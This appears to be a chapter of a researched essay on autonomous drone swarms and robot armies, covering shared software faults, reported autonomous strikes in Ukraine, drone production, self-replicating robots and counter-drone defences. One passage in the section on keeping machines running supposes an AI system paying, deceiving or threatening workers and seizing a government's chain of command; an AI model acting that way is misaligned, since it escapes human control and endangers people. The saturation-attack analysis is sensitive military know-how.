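A thousand drones running the same software can all make the same mistake, which a thousand human pilots would be unlikely to do. Suppose each drone has a 1% chance of mistaking a school bus for a military truck. If the errors are independent, about ten drones will attack buses, and rarely fewer than four or more than sixteen. If the error instead comes from something the drones share, such as a type of bus missing from their training images, then no drone makes it in 99 operations out of 100, and all thousand make it in the other one. Both cases average ten mistaken attacks per operation, but the shared fault concentrates the attacks in a single operation, which could kill far more children at once.

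Adding more drones that run the same program does not correct its mistakes. If five of them vote on what they see, they will agree on the same wrong answer, and their agreement will make it look more certain. A shared map spreads the error further. If one drone mistakes a bus for a truck, drones that never saw the bus can receive a report of a truck. To get independent readings, the makers would need different sensors or software trained on different pictures, which raises the cost of every machine.

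A software update can also introduce a fault after delivery, and an update sent to every unit puts the same fault in all of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that an update can greatly expand what a weapon does within a week of its entering service, while the rules for buying and approving weapons are designed for hardware that hardly changes.

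Shared faults make the average success rate a poor guide to how any one attack will go. A swarm that does well in tests could fail almost completely over a snow-covered city, and defenders who discover something the software cannot recognise can use it against every drone. But drones over ten cities meet different weather and streets, so a fault that depends on one scene will not appear everywhere at once.

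### What swarms have done so far

The Perdix test is still among the largest public demonstrations of drones that coordinate in flight. In October 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 small drones over China Lake in California. People set only the goals. The drones carried no weapons and did not have to find anyone who was hiding, so the test showed that about a hundred machines can organise themselves, but not that they can find targets.

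Reports from combat involve fewer machines and are harder to check. A UN panel of experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that forces on one side had hunted retreating convoys the year before with drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which may describe either what they were capable of or what they did. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode, or that one had killed anyone. The head of the manufacturer, STM, responded that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

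The evidence that Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021 is stronger, since the accounts came from the Israeli side. Israeli newspapers reported that a paratroop company had flown more than thirty missions with it to find militants and direct attacks on them. The army did not publish the number of drones or say which decisions it left to software. The reports support the claim that soldiers have used a swarm in war, but they give no reason to think the swarm chose whom to kill.

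Video of an attack is weak evidence of whether software or a person was flying the drone, because software and a skilled pilot look much alike. The maker of the Lancet says it has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human's work than automatic guidance. The drone's hardware is better evidence, because nobody can steer a drone remotely if it has no receiver.

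The Russian V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication, but they did have a computer that could recognise objects. CSIS therefore concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. It also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group, but a human may have redirected the drones, since V2Us intercepted in the following two months still had modems.

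The strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target. Kramer reports that Russian operators had programmed a Molniya to fly to a particular petrol station. According to Ukrainian officials and the drone experts he interviewed, onboard software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that it flew in a group of about six drones, none of which emitted radio signals.

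Most of the evidence comes from one side of the war, but some of it is physical. Investigators found no antennas on the drones, and they could read which classes of object the software had been trained to attack because the computers were unencrypted. Nvidia confirmed from the New York Times's photographs that it had made the computers. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times article, notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Times reporters saw parts of two other drones. The link between the deaths and the software therefore rests on the forensic team's account.

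Even if that account is entirely right, the software did not choose any of the people who died. It was looking for tanks of gas, and the drone failed to clear an apartment building and killed people sheltering below. The case shows that a cheap drone can pick an object without a human and that bystanders can die when one of the five jobs goes wrong. It provides little evidence about how well a drone can hunt people.

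Two Ukrainian claims describe drones attacking without human control. Small Wars Journal repeats a report that ten drones cut their link near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them with no human involved. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who develops drones himself, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024, and says that the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described more recent tests in Crimea against fuel stores and military equipment. A developer has an interest in making his products sound capable, but the Chasiv Yar claim is also awkward for Ukraine, which officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

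Expert opinion has changed with this evidence. The CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar said in an early 2025 interview, GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise describes AI handling single functions, such as tracking or navigation, and rarely the whole attack. By August 2026, Bondar was telling Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

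CSIS finds that Russia has continued to develop the V2U drone despite civilian casualties, whereas Maas and colleagues had expected accidents with early systems to reduce military enthusiasm, especially for complex drone swarms. An army that accepts such casualties has less reason to wait for reliable software.

Autonomous weapons are nevertheless not yet in widespread use, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report from November, though analysts believe that Russia has deployed them in Ukraine and the United States in Iran. The report also quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who considers frontier AI systems too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. His remark concerns much larger and more general models than the ones in these drones. A small program that recognises propane tanks can be good enough for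 an army that does not care what its drones hit when they fail.

### The largest swarms

Light shows fly by far the most drones at once. BGR's *China Shatters Another World Record With The Largest Drone Show Ever Performed* (2026) reports that a Chinese company flew 22,580 drones from one computer in February 2026, and that only 25 failed to take off. By June the record was 33,615, according to Udinmwen's *China’s latest drone spectacle transformed the night sky* (2026). These displays show that tens of thousands of small drones can launch and fly together with few failures. But designers normally plan each drone's path in advance, so the drones in a light show are not a swarm.

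Public tests of machines that react to one another are far smaller. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017 and about 200 in 2018. *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (Hively, 2026) describes a record set in August 2026 by 116 underwater drones that steered by camera without human help, in a pool. In March 2026, China's state broadcaster showed a military system called Atlas picking out a command vehicle from three similar targets and sending drones to strike it. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* relays the claim that one of Atlas's own command vehicles can manage up to 96 drones. Nobody outside China has verified any of this.

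Such broadcasts warrant caution. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarm control since 2021, including an aircraft that would direct ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded it, and its Ukrainian military contacts had not seen it, even though Russia readily tries unfinished weapons in combat. Western demonstrations with live explosives are also small. Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report, describes a Florida demonstration in which a single operator named three targets and three drones destroyed them. The software handled navigation, formation and the final approach.

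The autonomous groups used in combat for which there is physical evidence contain six or seven drones. Aguirre's smallest example needs about 30,000 times as many. Public tests have come closer, though the example is still about 1,000 times the size of the Chinese flight of 2018. Light shows, however, have grown much faster than such tests, from hundreds of drones to tens of thousands in ten years. Armies may be keeping larger swarms secret, or they may have little use for them, since a battlefield seldom has thousands of targets at once.

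### From one vehicle to a whole country

Striking a vehicle in a chosen area is much easier than searching a country for people, even with the same software. Suppose a drone makes one false alarm for every ten square kilometres it searches, and each false alarm causes it to destroy itself. If its operators send it to one square kilometre where they know a truck is parked, the chance of wasting it is about one in ten. If a swarm searches 600,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Ukraine, it loses 60,000 drones to false alarms in a single pass. Searching daily for three weeks would waste more than 1.2 million drones, over six times the number in Aguirre's smallest example.

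An industry that makes millions of drones could make enough to search the country for targets. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 100 metres wide covers 4.5 square kilometres in 45 minutes, the flight time of the drones in the February light show. About 133,000 such flights would cover the country once. An attacker who searched only the towns would need fewer than 7,000 if towns take up a twentieth of the land. The actual numbers would be higher, because a weapon would shorten each flight and buildings would block much of the view.

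Most of the people would be indoors, however, and a single view of a roof does not show who is inside. None of the attacks described above involved a machine that searched a building room by room. The operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a petrol station, which does not move and whose tanks look much the same from day to day. People who fear an attack, by contrast, can move at night, cover their windows and stay off the street.

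Over several weeks, the survivors would therefore look less and less like the people in the training images. Engineers could retrain the software with new footage. Kronshtadt has presented a system that does this with the user's own recordings, although the company's record on swarms is a reason to doubt how well the system works. The attacker would still have to recover the footage, check it and send new software to every machine, which would take the staff and communication links that an autonomous swarm was meant to do without.

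## Building, supplying and multiplying robots

Maas and colleagues doubted that swarms could soon kill a million people, mainly because factories made too few military drones. They relied on a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next ten years. At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million attack drones, a thousand times the forecast number.

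They knew the forecast might become outdated. People bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020, so an attack on that scale could become possible if the whole commercial industry switched to making weapons. States might also raise production quickly if they expected to fight an equal opponent instead of insurgents. Russia and Ukraine have since done much of both, turning commercial drone production to weapons and rapidly increasing output.

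### What factories make now

In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine made 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The 10 million figure is twice the estimate for 2025 that Dahm repeats. Most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by looking through the drone's camera and which usually destroy themselves on impact. Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 (UA.News, 2026, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*).

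Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, claims that his country can supply more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, according to Kommersant's *Мантуров*. He said Russian companies took a month to make that many in 2023.

| Machines | Per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all drones | 10 million | President's claim |
| Ukraine, FPV drones | Over 8 million | Stated capacity |
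| Russia, FPV drones | About 5.5 million | Stated capacity |
| Russia, long-range attack drones | 36,000 to 120,000 | Outside estimates |

The two figures for FPV drone production capacity come from Digi24's *15.000 de drone pe zi*, a Romanian report that also says more than 160 Ukrainian companies make these drones. Capacity is what factories could make with enough money and parts, so actual output may be lower.

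Estimates for long-range drones vary more. Glavcom's *Росія запланувала виробляти сотні тисяч дронів щороку*, which relays reporting by Politico, says that Russia can make over 36,000 Shahed and Geran drones a year. These are Iranian-designed and fly hundreds of kilometres. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated output at about 5,800 a month in August 2026, or 70,000 a year, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026). By October the same agency cited 10,000 drones a month, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). It also cited an order for more than 100,000 in 2026, according to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). The higher figures may include decoys or other models.

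Nearly all these numbers come from governments at war, which have reasons to exaggerate their own strength or the enemy's. Newspapers also introduce mistakes. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) relies on a press release about deliveries to the ministry, not production, and a government can increase deliveries by buying more of what factories already make. The percentage is also wrong, because deliveries grew to 3.7 times their earlier level, a rise of 270%.

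Even the lowest estimate of Russia's long-range drones for one year is 18 times the number Jane's expected the whole world to buy in ten years. Jane's was probably counting larger aircraft that return to base, so it failed to anticipate a new type of weapon as well as a larger market.

China may have more capacity to build drones than Russia or Ukraine, because its companies make most of the world's consumer drones and many of the parts in both countries' drones. Its government publishes no comparable figure for military drones.

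### What remains of the production argument

If Ukraine stored every drone it made, at the production rate Zelensky cited, it would have two million in about ten weeks. Making the 31 million implied by the rough estimate from Ukrainian casualties would take about three years. Limits on manufacturing therefore no longer rule out a million deaths.

However, both armies use up their drones almost as fast as they receive them, so high output does not necessarily build a large stockpile. The European Union's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, cited a Ukrainian forecast that Russia would use about 10 million drones in 2026 and 20 million in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia plans to launch 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027*. The 2026 figure is nearly twice the FPV capacity that Manturov claims, so either the forecast includes many other kinds of drones or one of the figures is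 wrong.

The aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko called 20 million drones "absolutely unrealistic". In Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*, he says the total depends on which drones people count. He expects about 60,000 jet-powered drones in 2027, or up to about 100,000 a year if Russia doubled its factory space. He finds FPV drones much harder to count because workers assemble them from compact kits in warehouses and small branches, so his objection is strongest for long-range drones.

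Production also limits attacks with long-range drones. LB.ua reports that Russia saves up drones to launch 600 to 1,000 in a day, then launches 150 to 200 a day while it rebuilds its stock. Its factories make 5,800 a month, or about 190 a day, so an attack with 1,000 drones uses up about five days' output. Russia had about 6,200 in stock in August 2026, enough for six such attacks.

An attacker therefore has millions of short-range drones, or about a hundred thousand a year that can reach a distant city. If Russia launched 100,000 long-range drones, it would have to kill an average of ten people per drone, counting the drones that defenders shot down, to cause a million deaths. There are enough short-range drones, but someone must first carry them to within a few kilometres of their victims.

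The supply of explosives could also limit an attack with FPV drones. The kits arrive without warheads, so a country with 10 million drones may not have enough explosive charges to arm them all.

The production argument therefore still applies to a surprise attack on several continents, which a global catastrophe would require. It is now much weaker for an attack on a neighbouring country or on an army's own population, because short-range drones would be enough.

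### What mass production does to the price

Factories usually make things more cheaply as they gain experience. Turchin used a standard calculator for manufacturing costs, which gave a sevenfold cut for a thousandfold increase in production. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so each doubling lowers the cost by about 18%:

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × 0.82ⁿ

If each doubling of production cuts the cost per machine to 82% of what it was, ten doublings cut it to about one seventh (0.82¹⁰). The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft factories in 1936. His version counts doublings of the total number of machines ever built, so each doubling takes longer than the last unless yearly output keeps growing.

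The table starts from 20 million attack drones already built at $500 each, which is a round assumption.

| Doublings | Drones ever built | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | $500 |
| 3 | 160 million | $280 |
| 8 | 5 billion | $100 |
| 10 | 20 billion | $70 |
| 20 | 21 trillion | $10 |

Manufacturers would have to build five billion drones before the price fell to Aguirre's $100. At Ukraine's target of 20 million a year, that would take about 250 years. Reaching $10, the price at which Turchin thought drones could become a global risk, would take trillions of drones, so manufacturing experience alone cannot make today's attack drone that cheap.

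Turchin reached a much lower price because he started from a toy that sold for $20 and probably cost less than $10 to make. That toy carried no weapon and could not recognise a person. He also expected market growth to lower the price, relying on a forecast that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021. Maas and colleagues give a figure of about 5 million for 2020, so the expected growth had not happened.

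A new manufacturing method could still cut costs faster than production experience does. Turchin mentions flat sheets that fold into three-dimensional machines, factories that make every part on site from raw materials, and software that does the engineering. He may be right about some of these, but no one can predict them from the learning curve of existing factories.

Armies also tend to spend their savings on better machines, so the price of the average drone can rise during a war even as each design gets cheaper to build. Russia has been moving its Geran production from propellers to jet engines, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Drones : la Russie produit désormais plus vite que l'Ukraine et les États-Unis* (2026) cites a price of about $100,000 for one jet model. That is still cheap for a weapon that flies so far, since an American Tomahawk cruise missile costs more than $2 million.

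### Humanoids and other general-purpose robots

A flying drone can't load a truck, change a battery or work in a factory. A fleet that had to maintain itself would need robots with arms, which are far less common than drones.

The research company Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, most of them from Chinese makers. If Zelensky's production claim is right, Ukraine makes twice that many drones in a day. But humanoid prices have fallen quickly. The Chinese company Unitree announced its R1 humanoid in 2025 at about $5,900, and the American-Norwegian company 1X offered its household robot NEO for $20,000.

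A cheap robot may not be able to replace a worker. The cheapest models are mainly for research and demonstrations, and they run for an hour or two per charge. When 1X opened orders for NEO, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

Industrial robots are much more common. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 542,000 installed in 2024 and nearly 4.7 million in operation. Most are arms bolted to a factory floor that repeat one job, such as welding car bodies. They could help build a robot army but could not travel with it, and technicians have to set them up again whenever the product changes.

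One million humanoids at $20,000 each would cost $20 billion, which a large state could afford. The industry would need 77 years to make them at the 2025 rate. If shipments doubled every year, the total would reach one million in six to seven years.

### Keeping the machines running

Dubber and Lazar compared a rogue armed robot to an industrial accident because every robot eventually runs out of something it needs. They listed fuel, ammunition and maintenance among those needs.

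The claim is hard to dispute for one machine, but how well it holds for a fleet depends on the kind of machines and who supplies them.

A drone that destroys itself in the attack needs almost no upkeep. Its battery must hold a charge and its parts must survive storage, but it needs no fuel or repair after launch. If an error launched one million such drones over cities, 30,000 people would die at the 3% success rate estimated from Ukraine, and half a million at Aguirre's 50%. The deadliest industrial accident, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, killed thousands within days. A large stockpile could therefore do far more harm than any past industrial accident before upkeep became a constraint.

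Upkeep matters much more for robots that must work for months, and breakdowns alone could destroy such a fleet. Suppose a robot works 20 hours a day and runs for an average of 1,000 hours before a serious fault. It then breaks down about every 50 days. If nobody repairs it, the number of working robots falls like this:

robots left = starting number × e^(−days ÷ 50)

Half of the fleet is out of action after 35 days, and fewer than 700 of one million robots still work after a year. If the robots were ten times as reliable, nearly half would still work after a year. Real machines wear out less regularly than the formula assumes, but it shows why an abandoned army of robots would be dangerous for weeks or months rather than decades.

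Repairs would take little labour if the robots could do them. In the same fleet, 20,000 robots would break down each day. At five hours each, repairs would occupy 5,000 robots full time, or half a percent of the fleet. Spare parts would be the harder problem, since each repair might need a motor, a sensor or a chip that the robots could not make.

A robot swarm would also need power and transport. A million robots drawing 500 watts each would need 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. They could steal electricity from buildings while the grid still worked. Drones with solar cells could recharge themselves, but Turchin thinks they would cover only about 10 kilometres a day and could not cross an ocean. He also calculates that a billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which only large cargo ships could carry. Ammunition is even heavier relative to the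 damage it does, and solar power cannot replenish it.

The argument of Dubber and Lazar would not apply to a fleet that controls its supply chain, but such control requires much more than guarding a factory. The Russian government has tried for years to free its drone industry from foreign suppliers. According to Glavcom, the state-owned plant that makes carbon fibre for drone bodies still got raw material from a Chinese state company, and Russian drone factories are bringing in workers from North Korea. Fakti.bg reports that China has begun to restrict exports of some motors, radio parts and speed controllers, though many components remain unrestricted. If a state with its own mines, steelworks and universities depends on other countries to build its drones, a runaway fleet that seized one assembly plant would soon run out of parts.

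People could also run the fleet's supply chain. In a war directed by a state, miners, drivers and technicians would do this as they do for any army, so the fleet's need for upkeep offers little reassurance in that case. An AI system acting against its operators would have to pay, deceive or threaten such workers until robots could replace them. Workers who understood what they were supplying could slow down, strike or sabotage the machines. An AI might meet less resistance if it took over a government's chain of command and the workers believed their orders were normal.

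Dubber and Lazar are right that the need for upkeep would stop most runaway machines, but this protection depends on human control of industry. It shrinks as robots take over more of mining, transport and repair.

### Robots that build robots

If robots did all the work of making robots, their number could grow exponentially. With a doubling time *T*, the number after a time *t* is:

robots = starting number × 2^(t ÷ T)

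Growing from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is ten years if the number doubles every year, or two and a half years if it doubles every three months. Half of the billion appear in the last doubling, so for most of the period people could see a growing industry but not yet a robot army large enough to alarm them.

The doubling time depends on how much work a new robot takes, including its share of the factory, the mine and the power station behind it. It also depends on how many robots do this work and how fast the old ones wear out:

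yearly growth = (share of robots that build ÷ robot-years of work per new robot) − share that wears out each year

doubling time in years = 0.69 ÷ yearly growth

In the following examples, a fifth of the robots wear out each year.

| Robot-years per new robot | Share that build | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 months |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 100% | 5 years |
| 6 | 100% | None, the fleet shrinks |

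In the second row, half the swarm's robots fight or guard territory. Growth slows to less than half its former rate, because robots still wear out at the same pace. To multiply quickly, the swarm would have to put off most of its fighting.

A single part that robots cannot make can also stop exponential growth. Suppose each robot needs an advanced chip, and human-run factories supply enough for 10 million robots a year. The robots would need about 100 years to grow from one million to one billion, however fast they made everything else. They could build their own chip factories, but those are among the most complicated plants in the world and rely on specialised machines from a handful of suppliers.

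Existing machines that copy themselves do so only in part. Turchin gives the example of RepRap, a 3D printer. It prints only some of its own plastic parts, and people buy the motors and electronics and assemble it. He also suggests that a large robot factory could build more factories, which he calls partial self-replication.

#### The "industrial explosion"

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, made the most direct attempt to estimate how fast such growth could be. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they assume that AI can already do all the thinking industry requires, then examine what would happen to physical production.

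Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in three stages. At first there are too few robots, so AI systems tell human workers what to do and how to do it better, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot-run factories make more robots and factories. With today's physical technology, they estimate, the whole system could copy itself about once a year. Much later, very small machines could build products from molecules. For this stage, Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks, based on comparisons with living things and on the way costs fall as production grows.

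The one-year estimate is close to the first row of the table above, where a new robot and everything behind it take one robot-year of work. It is plausible if robots become about as useful as human workers and their supporting industry continues to require little work. It would be far too short if each robot needed several years of work from others.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people and organisations take decades to change how they work around a new invention, and are especially slow where mistakes can kill. The paper is about AI in general rather than robot factories, but the same delays would affect building permits, power lines, mines and safety tests. Davidson and Hadshar could answer that an AI able to do all of industry's thinking would also plan, negotiate and train workers faster. That would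 shorten some delays, but concrete would still need time to harden and owners could still refuse to sell their land.

By Manturov's figures, Russia's capacity to make FPV drones grew thirtyfold in about three years during the war in Ukraine, doubling about every seven months. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Russia's output of Geran-2 drones rose nearly as fast, from barely 500 a month in mid-2024 to about 170 a day two years later. A government in a hurry can thus double its output of a simple machine in well under a year.

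However, Russia built the factories with workers, money, electricity and Chinese parts from a much larger economy, not with drones, and drone production used only a small share of what was available. Growth of this kind slows once an industry has absorbed the spare capacity around it. The carbon-fibre plant is a better guide to growth after that point. According to Glavcom, officials approved its new production line in May 2026, plan to finish the building in 2027 and expect full output by 2029. The line would provide material for 28,000 more drones a year, an increase of 78% in about three years. At that pace, doubling would take more than three and a half years.

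A shortage of ordinary metals would probably not prevent the building of a billion robots. At 50 kilograms each, they would weigh 50 million tonnes, less than 3% of the steel the world makes in a year. Rarer materials could be a tighter limit. If each robot needed two kilograms of rare-earth magnets for its motors, a billion would need two million tonnes, several times the world's yearly production. Opening new mines for these materials usually takes years, and the robots would have to open them before the later doublings of their population.

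### Microscopic replicators

The fastest proposed doubling times are for machines too small to see. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine the size of a large molecule that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine would become more than 68 billion. If nothing limited their growth, the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler noted that they would run out of chemicals long before that, but he feared that replicators able to feed on plants and soil might find enough. This scenario later became known as "grey goo".

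In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Freitas calculated how fast self-replicating nanomachines could consume living matter. He started from the energy it takes to break chemical bonds and form new ones, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Faster replicators would release more heat, making them easier to detect. On his assumptions, replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume all life. Freitas concluded that governments could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond, if they were monitoring for replicators.

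Freitas's reasoning rules out the world disappearing overnight, but it doesn't guarantee much warning. With exponential growth, most of the heat appears during the last few doublings, so a rise in the Earth's temperature would come very late. Monitors would have to find the first patches of replicators, perhaps by local heat or unusual chemicals. A warning would be of little use without defences, which Freitas also recommended building before anybody could build replicators.

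Drexler later gave the scenario less weight. He and Chris Phoenix, a researcher on the effects of nanotechnology, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that useful molecular factories would not need free-living replicators. A tabletop factory, with tiny machines fixed in place inside it, could run on prepared chemicals and outside power. It could make the parts for a second factory without being able to move, find food or evolve. A runaway replicator would need all those abilities, so they thought nobody would make one by accident. A determined group might build one on purpose, but with great difficulty and little to gain. Phoenix and Drexler worried more about an arms race in which states used molecular factories to make ordinary weapons cheaply and in huge numbers.

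The suitcase of fifty billion tiny weapons belongs to this second kind of danger, because the devices would come from a factory and would not copy themselves. Turchin gives each device a mass of 200 micrograms, which would make the suitcase weigh ten tonnes. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, published the same example with devices 200 microns (millionths of a metre) in size, so the right unit is almost certainly one of length. Even at that size, the devices would have to be slender for the suitcase to be light enough to carry. Solid cubes 200 microns across, as dense as water, would weigh 400 kilograms in all, while devices with a tenth of that volume would weigh 40 kilograms.

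Some chemists doubt that molecular factories of this kind are possible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that a machine could not place atoms one by one with tiny fingers. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so too few would fit around the reaction, and the atoms being placed would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the molecular machines in living cells build complex structures without them. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and with a limited range of materials, so they could not make the hard, dry devices Drexler had in mind.

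Microscopic replication is possible, since some bacteria copy themselves in about 20 minutes. Limited food, competition and predators keep them from covering the Earth. A designed replicator would have to overcome the same obstacles, using materials that nobody yet knows how to assemble into something that copies itself.

Engineers have had trouble making even insect-sized machines that work on their own. In 2018 Turchin cited RoboBee, a 0.08-gram flying robot that could not carry a useful battery or computer. The following year its builders flew a version without a cable, but only under lamps about three times as bright as sunlight. Maas and colleagues doubt that very small drones could do much more than observe, because such drones have too little room for power, computing and weapons. People also had to fold and assemble RoboBee in a laboratory, and it could not make any part of another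 RoboBee.

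## What can stop a swarm of robots

Defenders have to find a drone before they can stop it, and small drones that fly low are hard to find. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), even a radar on a rooftop or hill can detect them from only a few kilometres away, and radar is almost useless against first-person-view (FPV) drones. Ukraine therefore also listens for drones. Early in the war, its soldiers strapped networked mobile phones to utility poles and trees, and specialised microphones came later. Software combines the readings, predicts each drone's route and assigns a weapon to stop it.

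### The main kinds of defence

Jammers drown out the radio signals that connect a drone to its pilot, or the satellite signals it navigates by. One jammer can disrupt every vulnerable drone in range and needs no ammunition. But it also disrupts the defenders' own drones, and the enemy can easily locate its antenna. Jamming doesn't affect a drone that steers by its own camera and computer, or one whose pilot controls it through a fibre-optic cable.

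Guns fire the cheapest ammunition. The rapid-fire guns that protect American bases in the Middle East shoot hundreds of rounds within seconds, and each round costs a few dollars. But a drone may be in view for only a few seconds, and each gun has a short range and shoots at one target at a time. Defenders therefore need many guns, with crews, to stop a large group of drones that arrives together.

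Anti-aircraft missiles reach further than guns, but the Australian Army Research Centre points out that armies often use missiles costing millions of dollars against drones costing thousands. Interceptor drones, which ram an attacking drone or explode beside it, are cheaper. They also outrange guns, but not by enough to protect a large area from one place. Fighter aircraft can cover a whole region, but no country has enough of them to keep many in the air all the time.

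A laser shot costs little more than the electricity it uses, but the laser needs a clear line of sight and a large power supply, works poorly in smoke or bad weather, and must target drones one at a time. Microwave weapons damage the electronics of everything in their beam, and in one test the American Leonidas system brought down 49 drones at once. CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025) rates microwaves as the technology best able to defeat swarms. However, they could also damage civilian electronics, and Meduza reports that no army has yet tested them in combat. CNAS warns that the Pentagon often tests new defences against unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which creates false confidence.

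Nets and shelters work even if nobody sees the drone coming. In southern Lebanon, the Israeli army had no good way to jam or shoot down Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones, so it spread out its vehicles, fitted them with metal screens and hung nets over supply routes. Cheap drones carry too little explosive to destroy strong fortifications, and even an ordinary basement gives soldiers some protection. But nets protect only what is behind them, and people sheltering in basements eventually need food and water from outside.

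Defenders can also destroy drones before launch. Ukrainian forces say they are attacking Russian weapons factories and launch sites for this purpose, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Says It Intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian Drones in Record Attack*. One strike may destroy hundreds of drones, but the defenders must know where to aim, which is difficult when small workshops assemble the drones. Such strikes also don't help against a first attack that nobody expects.

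### How large attacks overwhelm defences

The simplest model of an attack on a defended target is:

machines getting through = attackers − interceptors × kill probability

An "interceptor" is any shot defenders can fire in time, whether a missile, a burst of gunfire or an interceptor drone. Its kill probability is the chance that it stops one attacker. If 10,000 drones attack and the defenders have 8,000 interceptors with a kill probability of 0.7, they stop 5,600 drones and 4,400 get through.

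The defenders cannot stop more than 5,600 drones, however many come:

| Attackers | Stopped | Get through | Share getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 5,600 | 4,400 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 5,600 | 14,400 | 72% |
| 200,000 | 5,600 | 194,400 | 97% |

Doubling the attack from 10,000 to 20,000 drones more than triples the number that get through. An attacker who expects strong defences therefore has good reason to launch all their drones at once.

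The formula favors the defenders because it assumes they never waste a shot, which requires them to see whether each shot has hit before they fire again. One shot at each of 10,000 drones leaves 3,000 flying. A second round of 3,000 shots leaves 900, and a third of 900 leaves 270, for a total of 13,900 shots. If the drones arrive too fast for anyone to check, the defenders must fire three shots at every drone, a total of 30,000, to get the same result.

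Interceptors must also be within range of the drones to stop them. If a country divides its 8,000 interceptors equally among ten distant cities, each city has 800, which can stop 560 drones. An attacker who sends all 10,000 drones to one city gets 9,440 of them through.

### The cost of stopping each drone

In a long war, the price of each interception matters as much as the number of interceptors. The cost-exchange ratio compares what the defender spends to stop one drone with what the attacker paid for it:

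cost-exchange ratio = interceptor price ÷ (kill probability × attacking drone's price)

The table uses a kill probability of 0.7. Meduza puts an American guided rocket at just under $30,000, and Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) puts a basic Russian Molniya drone at about $1,500. La Nouvelle Tribune gives the $100,000 price for the jet drone. The prices of the interceptor drone and the missile are assumed round numbers.

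| Interceptor | Attacking drone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 interceptor drone | $1,500 Molniya | 1.9 |
| $30,000 guided rocket | $1,500 Molniya | 29 |
| $30,000 guided rocket | $100,000 jet drone | 0.4 |
| $1 million missile | $100,000 jet drone | 14 |

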